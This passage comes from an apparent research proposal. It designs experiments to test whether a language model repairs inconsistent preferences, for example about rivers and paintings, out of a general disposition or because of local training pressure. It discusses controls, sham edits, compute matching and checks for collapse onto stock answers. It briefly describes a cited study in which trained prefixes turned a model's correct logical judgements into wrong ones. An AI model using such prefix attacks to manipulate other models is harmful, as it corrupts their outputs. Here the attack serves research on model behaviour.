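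More than one explanation could be true. For example, suppose the unpenalized copies had rates of 4 on rivers and 12 on paintings with sham edits, and 3 on rivers and 5 on paintings with real edits. Accuracy would then explain most of the gain on rivers, and self-repair would explain the gain on paintings.

### Controls

To check that notes can remove most of the cycles, the researchers should write a set themselves, with a clear rule for ranking paintings. If these notes work and the model's own notes don't, the model failed to find the problem or to write a useful rule. If the researchers' notes fail too, the experiment provides no evidence about self-repair.

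The sham edits should be useful changes that have nothing to do with consistency, such as a shorter style of answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that participants might accept any rule they were shown, so they included "control axioms" that reversed the sensible ones. Under one of these, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C over A. Participants accepted the control axioms only about 10% of the time. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports the criticism that nonsensical alternatives may have made the real rules look more attractive than they are. The same could happen if a model had to choose between removing a contradiction and adding a line of gibberish to its notes.

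All the copies should have the same amount of computation. The judge that Liao and colleagues trained for consistency also reasoned for longer after training, and longer reasoning can reduce contradictions by itself. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing*, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, although the full-sized GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. The unpenalized copies should get as many training updates as the penalized ones, and every copy should have the same token limit when it answers. The researchers should also report how many tokens each copy used, since copies with the same limit may use different amounts.

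The base model should not be distilled. A distilled model may have copied a consistent ranking of paintings, or a habit of reviewing its choices, from a larger model whose training only its developer knows. Researchers then couldn't rule out that earlier penalties had shaped its choices about paintings. A team could avoid this by starting from a pretrained model, checking which of its training examples came from other models, and doing the rest of the training itself.

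The hardest problem may be consistency that a model achieves by giving one answer to everything. A model that always picks the painting whose title comes first in the alphabet never produces a cycle. Several checks would expose this:

- Give the paintings new titles. Choices based on the alphabet will change, while choices based on the descriptions should not.
- Offer two identical descriptions under different labels, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* did with investments.
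- Include easy cases, such as a painting in good condition against the same one with a hole in it.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) shows why such checks are necessary. The researchers trained prefixes, strings of numbers placed before a question, to turn a model's correct judgements about logic into incorrect ones. The prefixes also worked on logical forms they had not been trained on. Random prefixes of the same overall size did not have this effect on Google's Gemma, so the learned ones did more than disturb the model. But more than 93% of the time, the models gave the answer that the prefix favoured, so a large part of the apparent transfer was a broad preference for one answer.

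A model that has collapsed onto stock answers should also lose accuracy on a different set of questions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* argues from this that its models learned something more general, because their accuracy held up on the new set. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) checks five models on 500 questions each from tests of mathematics, common sense and factual accuracy, and finds that four kinds of consistency training changed accuracy little. These checks would be worth repeating on the river questions. They can't detect a collapse on the painting questions, which have no correct answer, so the researchers would still need the new titles and the easy cases.

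### If training produced the self-repair

Even if the real edits work and the model removes cycles among paintings that no penalty ever covered, a supporter of the training-pressure view could still say that the model learned to do this in training.

Some developers already train habits very close to self-repair. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems in which a language model detects conflicts between new information and its stored memories, then replaces or deletes the old entries. In one system, Mem-α, reinforcement learning teaches the model whether, when and how to update its memory. If such a model found and removed a contradiction in its notes about paintings, it would be repairing itself because it was trained to.

 

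Both explanations can therefore be true of the same model, and the disagreement that remains is about breadth. A general disposition should lead the model to repair contradictions of kinds that its training never covered, while local pressure should affect only the questions it was applied to and others much like them. The crossed design separates the two if the unpenalized copies don't repair themselves but the penalized ones do. These invented cycle rates are for paintings only:

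| What the penalty on rivers taught | No penalty, real edit | Penalty, sham edit | Penalty, real edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency about rivers only | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A broad habit of choosing consistently | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| A disposition to find and repair contradictions | 12 | 12 | 4 |

In the last row, the penalty has no effect on paintings until the model can edit its own notes. That result would show that training produced the disposition and that the model made the repairs through its own edits.

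If the unpenalized copies also repair themselves, the disposition was there before the experiment, and critics can attribute it to earlier training on similar questions. A stricter test would train the model to be inconsistent. The researchers would reward it for choosing painting A over B, B over C, and C over A, much as the three annotators' majority choices would. They would then show the model these choices and offer it a real or a sham edit, without mentioning the cycle.

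Pressure on similar questions now favours keeping the cycle, so if this local pressure explains the model's repairs, the model should leave the cycle alone. If a general disposition explains them, the model should at least try to remove it. If the model identifies the conflict in its notes and settles on a ranking, local pressure can't be the reason, because it rewarded keeping the cycle.

A failure would be harder to interpret, since a real disposition might be too weak to overcome the new training. The researchers could vary the number of rewarded examples, from ten to several thousand, to find how many it takes before the model stops repairing the cycle. They should also score the notes separately from the later choices. A model might write a sensible ranking and still choose in circles. It would then have found the contradiction and tried to remove it, but its weights would have had more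 effect on its choices than its notes did.
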